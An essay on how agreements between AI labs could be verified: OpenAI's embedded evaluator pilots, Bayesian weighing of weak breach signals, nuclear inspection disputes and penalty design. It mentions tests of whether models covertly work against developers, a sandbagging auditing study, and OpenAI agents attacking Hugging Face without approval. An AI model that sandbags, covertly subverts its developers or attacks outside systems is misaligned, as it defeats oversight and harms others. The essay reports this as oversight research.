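Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, as METR does. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Organisation | Scope | Access | Publication |
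|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the quality of its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
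| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot. Transluce also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). METR's review of monitoring was still under discussion when OpenAI made its announcement.

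Apollo has published the most detailed terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

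*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evaluator Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer told Apollo that a job logged as a hardware test had produced a new model. Apollo couldn't publish her account on her word alone. It could look for the model's checkpoints, but they might fall outside the agreed models and periods. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers wouldn't know whether OpenAI was hiding a breach or thought the engineer was wrong.

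Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list can contact the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, believes the company wants to "quietly walk back" the September promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's review will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Korbak has his own dispute with the company, but the published terms support the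 critics' main point about access.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR, whose report WXPR carried, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says the access should help assessors find failures that OpenAI hadn't anticipated, and links the pilots to the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord but not Altman's promise, and welcomes them anyway because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act.

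### Would they notice a breach?

None of these evaluators is assigned to check an agreement between labs, because no such agreement exists. If one did, they might come across evidence of a breach while doing other work. Goodfire will monitor training runs, so it could notice an undeclared one. Apollo will examine whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and the records it needs for this could show that staff were using a new model during a waiting period. METR will sample a single run at OpenAI, so it would probably miss a forbidden run elsewhere.

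METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of detecting a secret breach, because its access isn't limited to one run or an agreed list of claims. But its six members can read only a small part of what a company of 5,300 people produces. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have bigger teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

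The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much material inspectors may have to read. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If all three had divided the messages among themselves and read for eight hours each day, they would have had about seven seconds per message. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

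Checking whether a lab has kept to a compute cap should need less reading than assessing every risk. Evaluators could start with the largest jobs, trace the latest models back through their checkpoints and compare the total chip-hours with the cloud invoices. They would need the right to see all of these records, which matters more for this check than access to model behaviour.

### Could they tell the rivals?

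For now, evaluators can warn rivals mainly by publishing their findings. METR could publish its findings from Anthropic without the company's approval, although Anthropic might redact the figures. Apollo could publish its conclusion about OpenAI, but OpenAI could limit the supporting evidence. If Apollo reported only at the end of its four months, a 90-day secret run might also have finished by then.

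A private warning would be harder. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has signed binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, Clubic reports. METR is also assessing OpenAI, so this separation protects both companies' secrets, but it would also prevent some useful comparisons. If SpaceX's records showed that Anthropic had leased 280,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic's logs accounted for only 230,000, evaluators who could see only one company's records wouldn't notice the difference.

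An agreement could solve both problems by naming a body to which evaluators may report a suspected breach within, say, two days. The evaluators' contracts would have to permit this explicitly, and a few people at that body would need permission to compare records from different labs.

### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator who depends on a lab for money or future work has a reason to avoid accusing it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

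METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. Its funders are individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR still depends on labs for access, and the labs choose their reviewers. NDTV reports that, before the terms were settled, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

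Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Labs that signed an agreement could pay into a common fund and let an independent board assign the evaluators. A lab could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose a friendlier one or dismiss one who found a problem.

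Audit laws can also take some of these decisions away from labs. Illinois's frontier safety law requires audits, which a lab can't end as it could a voluntary pilot. But an auditor would have little reason to look for breaches of a private agreement unless they also affected the lab's legal duties. If the audit covers the lab's published safety framework, copying the agreement into that framework would give the auditor a reason to check for breaches, and it would also help whistleblowers.

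### Why labs can't simply inspect each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results, as OpenAI described that August. They tested only publicly released models, so neither had to show the other its training runs or unreleased work.

Checking a compute cap would require much more sensitive information. A rival who read a lab's job logs could learn which experiments had worked, how large its next model was and when it might be ready. Labs could also use this information to co-ordinate release dates or prices, so exchanging it could raise antitrust questions even if they intended only to check a safety rule.

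The agreement raises a separate antitrust problem. US courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight warns that if a court saw a pacing agreement as nothing more than a restriction on output, it would be unlikely to accept a safety justification. Courts judge other collaborations under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. A court would view a promise to invest together in safety research, with each lab setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because a lab can invite them without making an agreement with its rivals.

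A neutral body could let labs check each other without exchanging records. Its evaluators would examine each lab and tell the other parties only "compliant", "not compliant" or "cannot tell". Each answer carries at most log2(3), or about 1.6, bits of information, so monthly answers would reveal at most about 19 bits a year about each lab. The body should apply only the limit in the agreement. If rivals could ask whether a run exceeded any size they chose, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow its size to about a thousandth of the original range.

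A verdict of "cannot tell" keeps the body from treating missing evidence as proof of innocence. If evaluators could account for only 950,000 of a lab's million chips over 90 days, the other 50,000 could have done enough computation to break the earlier cap of 10^26 FLOP, so a verdict of "compliant" would be a guess. A cheating lab would prefer "cannot tell" to "not compliant" and might lose records on purpose, so the agreement would need a deadline for producing records.

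Inspectors might often be unable to tell whether a lab has broken a rule that is less exact than a compute cap. In its review of Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

Rivals would also have to trust an answer they couldn't check. They could agree on the method in advance and let a second team, with the same duty of confidentiality, repeat some of the examinations. This would protect trade secrets and limit the exchange of commercial plans, but an unlawful agreement to slow down would still be unlawful unless the government granted a waiver or set the limit itself.

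## Combining weak signals and deciding when to raise an alarm

An evaluator who has to answer "cannot tell" may still have noticed something odd, such as missing job logs. Rivals outside the lab often have less evidence, perhaps a jump in power use or a rumour. Each of these signs should change how likely a breach seems, even though none proves one, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the change.

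### How much one signal should count

Suppose rivals start with a 5% estimate, called the prior, that a lab is secretly training during a pause. They then see a signal, such as a sharp rise in power use, that appears in 80% of breaches but in 10% of innocent cases.

Imagine 1,000 labs in this position. Fifty are cheating, and 40 of those show the signal. The other 950 are innocent, but 95 of them show it too. Of the 135 labs with the signal, 40 are cheating, or about 30%. Bayes's rule puts this calculation into a formula, where B is a breach, S is the signal and P(B | S) is the probability of a breach given the signal:

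P(B | S) = P(S | B) × P(B) / [P(S | B) × P(B) + P(S | not B) × P(not B)]

= 0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

Odds make it easier to add more evidence. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The signal is 8 times as common in breaches as in innocent cases (0.80/0.10), so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 19, which is about 30% again. A second signal with the same rates would make the odds 64 to 19, or about 77%, if the two signals are independent, meaning that among cheating labs, and also among innocent ones, seeing one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing the other.

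People often expect a much higher figure than 30% because they forget how rare breaches are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) calculated that a system for detecting computer intrusions might need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, because it examines so many harmless events for every attack.

Frequent checks on a lab cause a similar problem. If there is a 5% chance that the lab starts a breach during a year, the chance that it starts on a particular day is about 1 in 7,300. A daily test that catches 80% of breaches and flags 1% of days without a breach would raise three or four false alarms a year, and more if it were used on several labs. Only about 1% of alarms would indicate a real breach.

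Waiting for more alarms can help. If the test's errors on different days are independent, a second alarm the next day raises the probability of a breach to about 47%, and a third raises it to over 98%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer security, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. But waiting doesn't help if an innocent cause persists, such as a popular new product that raises power use and sets off the alarm every day.

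### When signals share a cause

If a satellite image and a utility's records show the same rise in power use, they count as one signal of a breach. The records confirm that the rise is real, but they would show it whether the lab was cheating or serving more customers. The records therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a breach stays near 30%.

It can be hard to notice that several reports have one source. In 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had stockpiles of biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, two official investigations found that he relied on CIA data mainly from one informant, code-named Curveball. Anyone who counted Powell's speech and the CIA's data as separate evidence would have counted Curveball twice.

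Suppose a lab's power use has risen, it has suddenly advertised for dozens of engineers, and an anonymous tipster has accused it of secret training. The rates in this table are invented.

| Signal | Breaches | All innocent cases | Innocent cases with the signals in the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in power use | 80% | 10% | – |
| Burst of hiring | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Anonymous tip | 20% | 1% | 10% |

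Multiplying the signals' likelihood ratios, 8 × 5 × 20 = 800, gives a 98% probability of a breach, but this is valid only if the signals are independent. A successful new product both uses more power and requires more staff, so half of the innocent labs with a rise in power use are also hiring. That is the same share as among cheating labs, so the hiring adds no evidence and its ratio falls to 1. The tipster may also have seen the busy machines and new recruits and drawn the wrong conclusion. This makes tips more common at innocent labs with both signals, which lowers the tip's ratio to 2. The combined ratio is then 8 × 1 × 2 = 16, and the probability of a breach is 46%.

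Rivals could check whether the lab had recently launched a product. They could also ask the tipster for details that no outsider could guess, such as the secret job's number and start date. If that restored the tip's ratio to 20, the probability would be 89%.

### How much evidence to require

Whether 46% is enough depends on what the rivals plan to do. Let F be the loss from taking a step against an innocent lab, and M the loss from failing to take it against a cheating one. If the probability of a breach is p, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and holding back costs p × M. Acting is better when

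p > F / (F + M)

With invented losses, the thresholds might look like this:

| Step | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the lab a question | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Inspect the lab | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| End the agreement | 90 | 10 | 90% |

An unnecessary question wastes a few hours, an unnecessary inspection exposes trade secrets, and ending the agreement by mistake could restart the race. Waiting to end the agreement does less harm, because the other labs can inspect the suspected lab in the meantime. By these thresholds, one signal at 30% justifies a question and the compound case at 46% justifies an inspection. The analyst who got 98% would have ended the agreement, even though a popular product may have caused the signals.

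*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a similar escalation when findings are ambiguous. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and in extreme cases could demand that the suspect switch off its computing clusters. A lab that knew the thresholds might commit several small violations and keep the evidence for each just below the threshold. To deter this, the paper suggests imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, even when the evidence is inconclusive.

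How many breaches a stricter threshold misses depends on how accurate the measurements are. Suppose a lab with a million chips is hiding the work of 50,000 of them, and a verifier compares the lab's declarations with measurements of what the chips were doing. Suppose also that the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The table covers standard deviations of 20,000 and 50,000 chips.

| False alarms per check | Breaches caught, error of 20,000 chips | Breaches caught, error of 50,000 chips |
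|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 39% |
| 5% | 80% | 26% |
| 1% | 57% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 28% | 2% |

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The IAEA's safeguards glossary warns that someone could remove nuclear material from a large plant and hide the loss within measurement uncertainty. If an operator's figures differ from an inspector's by more than measurement error can explain, the agency treats the difference as a sign of possible diversion that needs further investigation.

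### When the prior is a guess

Nobody has a record of past breaches between AI labs from which to calculate a prior. If rivals start at 1% instead of 5%, one signal with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises their estimate to 7%, and two independent ones raise it to 39%. If they start at 20%, the same evidence raises it to 67% and 94%. By the thresholds above, a rival that started at 1% wouldn't ask a question after one signal, while one that started at 20% would demand an inspection. After two signals, the rival that started at 20% would end the agreement.

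*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models an arms-control inspection using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which events make others more likely. Such a network could show a new product causing both higher power use and more hiring. But according to the paper, data for choosing the links and probabilities are hard to find in this field. Labs could at least agree on the likelihood ratios in advance and then report the result for several priors. That would show how much of a disagreement came from the evidence and how much from distrust.

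The WMD Commission, which investigated the mistakes US intelligence agencies made before the Iraq war, criticised the agencies for failing to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) concluded that senior officials had first outlined a threat and then collected information to fill in the details.

An analyst who looks only for signs of guilt will probably find some, even at an innocent lab. If each of 20 independent signals appears in 10% of innocent cases, an innocent lab has a 61% chance of showing at least two. The signals that don't appear should count in the lab's favour.

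### Hidden signals and silence

In the original example, the power signal is absent in 20% of breaches and 90% of innocent cases. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, which lowers the probability of a breach from 5% to 1.2%.

But a lab that knows its rivals are watching its power use could pause other work to make room for the secret run. If the signal then appeared in only 20% of breaches, its absence would lower the probability of a breach only to 4.5%, and rivals who still used the old rates would greatly underestimate that probability.

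*Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives a way to evade each method it discusses, such as buying through shell companies or putting a data centre inside a power plant. It argues that several methods together can cover each other's weaknesses. Combining methods helps less if one trick defeats several of them. For example, a lab that rents chips through an intermediary hides the purchase and also moves the power use to someone else's building.

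Silence from employees is weak evidence of compliance when few of them would know about a breach. In the earlier example, 50 insiders had a 12% chance of exposing a breach within 90 days. If nobody speaks up in that time, the probability of a breach falls only from 5% to 4.4%. With 500 insiders it would fall to 1.5%, but only if they were free to talk. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that a cheater might physically or digitally block staff from reaching the verifier, and suggests regular in-person interviews.

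A refusal to answer questions can also be evidence of cheating, depending on how often innocent labs refuse. If 60% of cheating labs and 30% of innocent ones refuse, because both have trade secrets, cheating labs are only twice as likely to refuse. If the agreement made refusal itself a breach, innocent labs would rarely refuse. If only 3% of them did and the rate for cheating labs stayed at 60%, cheating labs would be 20 times as likely to refuse.

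### Measuring error rates with planted violations

Most of the error rates in these calculations are guesses, and researchers proposing ways to monitor AI agreements rarely have better figures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, ranks 28 mechanisms by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. Measuring error rates requires planting violations among innocent cases, then counting how many violations the inspectors find and how many innocent parties they accuse.

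The United States did this with nuclear weapons in 1967. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how inspectors, nearly all of them serving military officers, tried to tell 40 real weapons from 32 fakes. The table's fourth column is calculated from their results using Bayes's rule, assuming that 5% of weapons are fake. The last column counts the classified facts exposed over the whole exercise.

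| What inspectors could examine | Fakes they identified | Real weapons they called fake | Chance that a "fake" verdict is right | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the weapon | 3% | 15% | 1% | 34 |
| Also inside open access doors, with Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 17% | 41 |
| Also photographs and other radiation detectors | 53% | 8% | 26% | 60 |
| Also X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 39% | 112 |

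Inspectors with the least access were five times as likely to call a real weapon fake as to recognize a fake one, so their accusations were evidence of innocence. The agency suspected that some were guessing. Greater access made inspectors much more accurate but exposed more than three times as many secrets, a trade-off that labs would also face.

The testers also tampered with 187 analyses of uranium and plutonium in laboratories run by the host. Inspectors caught only seven, mostly because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory. An evaluator who relies on logs that a lab can edit is in a similar position to those inspectors.

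Other exercises have each tested a single case. In 2014 the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban, staged a mock explosion site in Jordan after several years of planning. Its *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* reports that inspectors narrowed 1,000 square kilometres down to more than 20 areas and found radioactive traces in one of them. They began with less intrusive methods such as overflights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that a former Swiss military site held no nuclear weapons. These exercises show that the methods can work, but one staged violation and one innocent site are too few to estimate error rates.

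In a similar trial with AI models, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared ten models and another had to work out which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A lab could use such a model to evade a capability cap. Ten models and a single team of investigators are too few to estimate detection rates, according to the paper. Some techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

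*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) measured error rates in a simulation. Honest participants set off false alarms in 4.4% to 5.4% of rounds, close to the intended 5%. At 5% a round, an honest participant would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent rounds. A stricter threshold kept the total risk of a false alarm to 6.5% or less, but delayed the detection of one kind of cheating. A cheater who knew the audit schedule could leave no discrepancy to find by misreporting only between audits. When cheaters didn't know the schedule, the auditor caught them in every trial, after about one or two rounds on average.

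Labs could run trials like these before relying on any alarm. A small team inside each lab would stage harmless violations, such as labelling a permitted training job as inference, and tell only a referee. The trials would also cover periods when the lab was only busy with a product launch, to see whether the evaluators raised a false alarm. Testing all the signals in the same trials would show how often they appear together.

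The labs would need many trials to measure these rates precisely. If evaluators caught 16 of 20 planted violations and raised 5 false alarms in 50 innocent cases, the measured rates would be 80% and 10%, as in the first example. But the 95% intervals would be 56% to 94% for detection and 3% to 22% for false alarms. With a prior of 5%, the probability of a breach after an alarm could be anywhere from about 12% to 60%. Even these rates might not apply to a determined cheater. In the 1967 test, the evaders improved with practice, and the last team of inspectors, all professional scientists, detected no tampering.

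## Disputed accusations and how the parties respond

Rivals with enough evidence to question a lab can start by doing so privately. Suppose they suspect the lab is training a model on 50,000 rented chips during a pause. The lab might explain that the chips are serving a new product. If that doesn't satisfy them, they could ask for more access, such as the site's job logs or a visit by evaluators. Someone then has to decide whether the lab broke the agreement and, if it did, choose a penalty that fits the breach.

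A private question lets an innocent lab correct a mistake before its reputation suffers, though it also gives a guilty one time to hide evidence. Governments have had many such disputes over nuclear weapons. In the three below, the suspicion was probably or certainly wrong, and the dispute took from 80 days to more than a decade to settle.

### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so it estimated yields from seismic waves recorded abroad. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

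M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the magnitude of the waves and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants fitted to past tests with known yields, and the last term corrects for the rock under each site.

The United States had fitted its formula mainly to tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so the same explosion looks bigger there. The problem had already appeared in a US test in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

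After the limit took effect in 1976, US estimates put several Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the formula needed a correction, but they chose one about half as large as the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made false accusations more likely. If the bias in Kazakhstan had been as large as in Alaska, a 150-kiloton test would still have looked like 290 kilotons after half the correction (150 × √3.75).

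Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* supported the charge. It described the correction to yield estimates as a way to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and pointed out that Soviet tests soon appeared to be at twice the limit again. But a correction that was too small could also have made the tests look that large. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for geology. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best correction, a few tests still seemed to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would explain.

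That error was large. At the accuracy the US government claimed for its method, 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that Soviet violations were likely because the United States couldn't verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, though being unable to verify compliance isn't evidence of a violation.

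In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured explosions at each other's test sites. The US government's preferred on-site method measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140 kilotons, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. US officials said the test had complied with the treaty. By 1990 the US government had stopped calling Soviet violations likely, and the Senate approved the treaty with new verification arrangements.

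van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute lasted so long because the agencies judging whether the treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing. They weren't neutral either, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the government for the Soviet yield data.

The treaty's original protocol required both sides to exchange the yields of past tests, which would have helped. But the exchange had to wait for ratification, and the data didn't arrive until 1988. Labs could calibrate their measurements on the day an agreement starts. Each lab would run a job of known size while verifiers recorded its power use, so nobody would have to judge one lab's machines by another's.

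### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. A year earlier, Russia had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. RFE/RL reports that CIA analysts first told senior officials the tremor was a nuclear explosion, and that Russia denied it and demanded an apology. *The Washington Times* published the suspicion in late August, after which the dispute could no longer be settled quietly.

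The analysts had some reason for suspicion, because Russia was carrying out weapons experiments at the site that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*, Russia said these were subcritical tests, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction and which the treaty permits.

But the tremor came from under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site. An automatic system had located it there within about an hour. Richards and Kim (1997) also compared a Finnish station's recordings of the tremor and of an earlier explosion at the test site. The gap between the arrival of the faster and slower waves was about eight seconds longer for the tremor, so it couldn't have happened at the test site. The relative strength of the two waves was typical of an earthquake, and a small aftershock followed four hours later. The nearest station in the treaty's monitoring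 network was out of action that day, so some of the best evidence came from outside the network.

The CIA's director eventually asked an outside panel to review the case. On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA announced that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, but that experts couldn't tell for certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Many seismologists thought it was plainly an earthquake, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

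Richards and Kim pointed out in October that US officials were in an awkward position, because if they accepted that the event was an earthquake, critics would ask why it had taken them so long. A lab that had publicly accused a rival would have the same reason to avoid admitting a mistake, so someone other than the accuser should decide whether a breach occurred.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ni

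In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear weapons programme. By summer 1998, US officials suspected that it was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ni. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that the military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was also working on this site, and had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor.

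North Korea first said the site stored food, and later that it served national security. It denied any nuclear purpose but wanted $300 million to let inspectors in. After four rounds of talks, it agreed to a visit in return for help with growing potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. US officials insisted they weren't paying for access and that food aid was separate and humanitarian. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million.

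Fourteen Americans reached the site on 20 May 1999, 65 days after the agreement, and spent three days measuring and filming all the underground areas. They found bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The US government concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the 1994 agreement.

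The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that sceptics still suspected North Korea of moving equipment out, citing satellite images of extra vehicles and people at the site before the visit. The State Department replied that construction hadn't reached the stage when equipment would be there. FAS's *Kumchangni* adds that the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor but could hold a plutonium plant after substantial changes. The tunnels were still empty on a second visit in May 2000.

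Inspectors could establish what was in the tunnels, but not what North Korea had meant to put there. Inspecting a data centre would be even harder. North Korea couldn't easily have removed every trace of a reactor in 65 days, but a lab could stop a training job in seconds and delete the logs in minutes. The chips might really be serving customers by the time evaluators arrived.

### Refusals, secret sources and false accusations

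An innocent lab could have reasons to refuse an inspection, even though refusing looks suspicious. The site might hold an unreleased model or customers' data. The lab's lawyers might object because of a pending lawsuit. The lab might also fear that allowing one inspection would encourage rivals to ask for one every month, or it might want something in return, as North Korea did. Labs could remove some of these reasons by agreeing in advance on the terms of access, including who may enter and what they may copy.

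The accuser may also have secrets that keep it from sharing its evidence. The United States classified the values of A and B in its formula, so the Soviet Union couldn't check the calculation behind the charges. If a lab's evidence is a photograph of a job log that only five people could open, showing it to the accused could identify the employee who took it. The accuser could instead show the photograph to a neutral body, which would use it only to decide where to inspect, and would base its finding on what the inspectors saw. The employee would be safer, but some true accusations would fail because the inspectors arrived too late.

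Rivals may also falsely accuse a lab for their own gain. An accusation made just before a share offering could cost the lab billions of dollars, and an inspection could occupy its best engineers for weeks. If the lab had to stop a training run while evaluators investigated, its competitors would gain that time.

An agreement could require the accuser to sign a statement of its evidence and pay for the inspection if the accusation proved baseless. Penalizing every failed accusation would discourage honest ones, so penalties should apply only when the accuser knew the accusation was false or didn't care whether it was true.

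### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Sometimes even an inspection won't settle whether a lab cheated. Economists have studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. If the price falls, a member may have secretly produced more, or customers may have bought less. Clarke (1983) cites the economist George Stigler's point that what looks like cheating may be only an unusual observation.

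Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled how a cartel could police itself in these conditions. The members hold back production as long as the price stays above an agreed level. If it drops below that level, they all compete freely for a fixed time, then hold back again.

In the model's equilibrium, no member cheats, so they all know that weak demand caused each fall in price. They punish each other anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

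The same reasoning can be applied to labs, using invented numbers. A month of joint restraint is worth 10 to each lab and a month of racing is worth 4. A lab that secretly cheats for a month gains an extra 5. An alarm goes off in 10% of months when everyone complies and in 80% of months when one lab cheats. After an alarm, the labs race for T months and then return to restraint. If v is a lab's average monthly payoff under this arrangement, cheating doesn't pay when

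5 < (0.80 − 0.10) × T × (v − 4)

The right-hand side is the extra chance of causing a punishment, multiplied by what the cheater loses from that punishment. Honest labs go 10 months between alarms on average, so v = (100 + 4T)/(10 + T). With one month of punishment, the right-hand side is 3.8 and cheating is still worthwhile. Two months raises it to 7, which is enough to deter cheating, but honest labs then spend a sixth of their time racing. If better monitoring cut false alarms to 1% a month, deterring cheating would still take two months of punishment, but honest labs would race only about 2% of the time.

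Labs differ from cartels in two important ways. A price war has few lasting effects, but a model that a lab trains during two months of racing still exists when the labs resume restraint. Labs should therefore prefer punishments other than racing, such as fines or closer monitoring. Members in the cartel model also all see the same price. If labs relied on private evidence, one might start punishing and the others might mistake this for cheating, so a neutral body would have to announce each alarm.

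### Permanent punishment or forgiveness

The labs could instead threaten to end the agreement permanently after the first alarm. This would be a stronger deterrent, but with a false alarm in 10% of months, an agreement between honest labs would have only a 28% chance of lasting a year (0.9^12).

Tit for tat, where each party copies the other's last move, is milder, but one error can still start a long feud. If Lab A wrongly believes that Lab B has cheated, A retaliates, B retaliates in turn, and so on. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared ways to stop such feuds. A generous player sometimes cooperates even after the other has defected. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without striking back. Wu and Axelrod found generosity highly effective against players who hadn't adapted to errors, and contrition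 even better against players who had.

If both labs forgive 10% of apparent breaches, a feud lasts nine retaliations on average. If they forgive a third, it lasts two.

A lab whose agents break a rule without its approval, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face, could show contrition by admitting the breach and accepting a penalty. Contrition doesn't help after a false alarm, because the accused lab has done nothing wrong and the accuser thinks it is right to punish. The labs would then need either some generosity or a finding from a neutral party that both accept.

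### Challenge inspections in MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which includes a procedure for disputes between states. A country with a concern notifies the suspected country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Much of this procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply.

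If the explanation fails, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused country must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, who are chosen from lists prepared in advance. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

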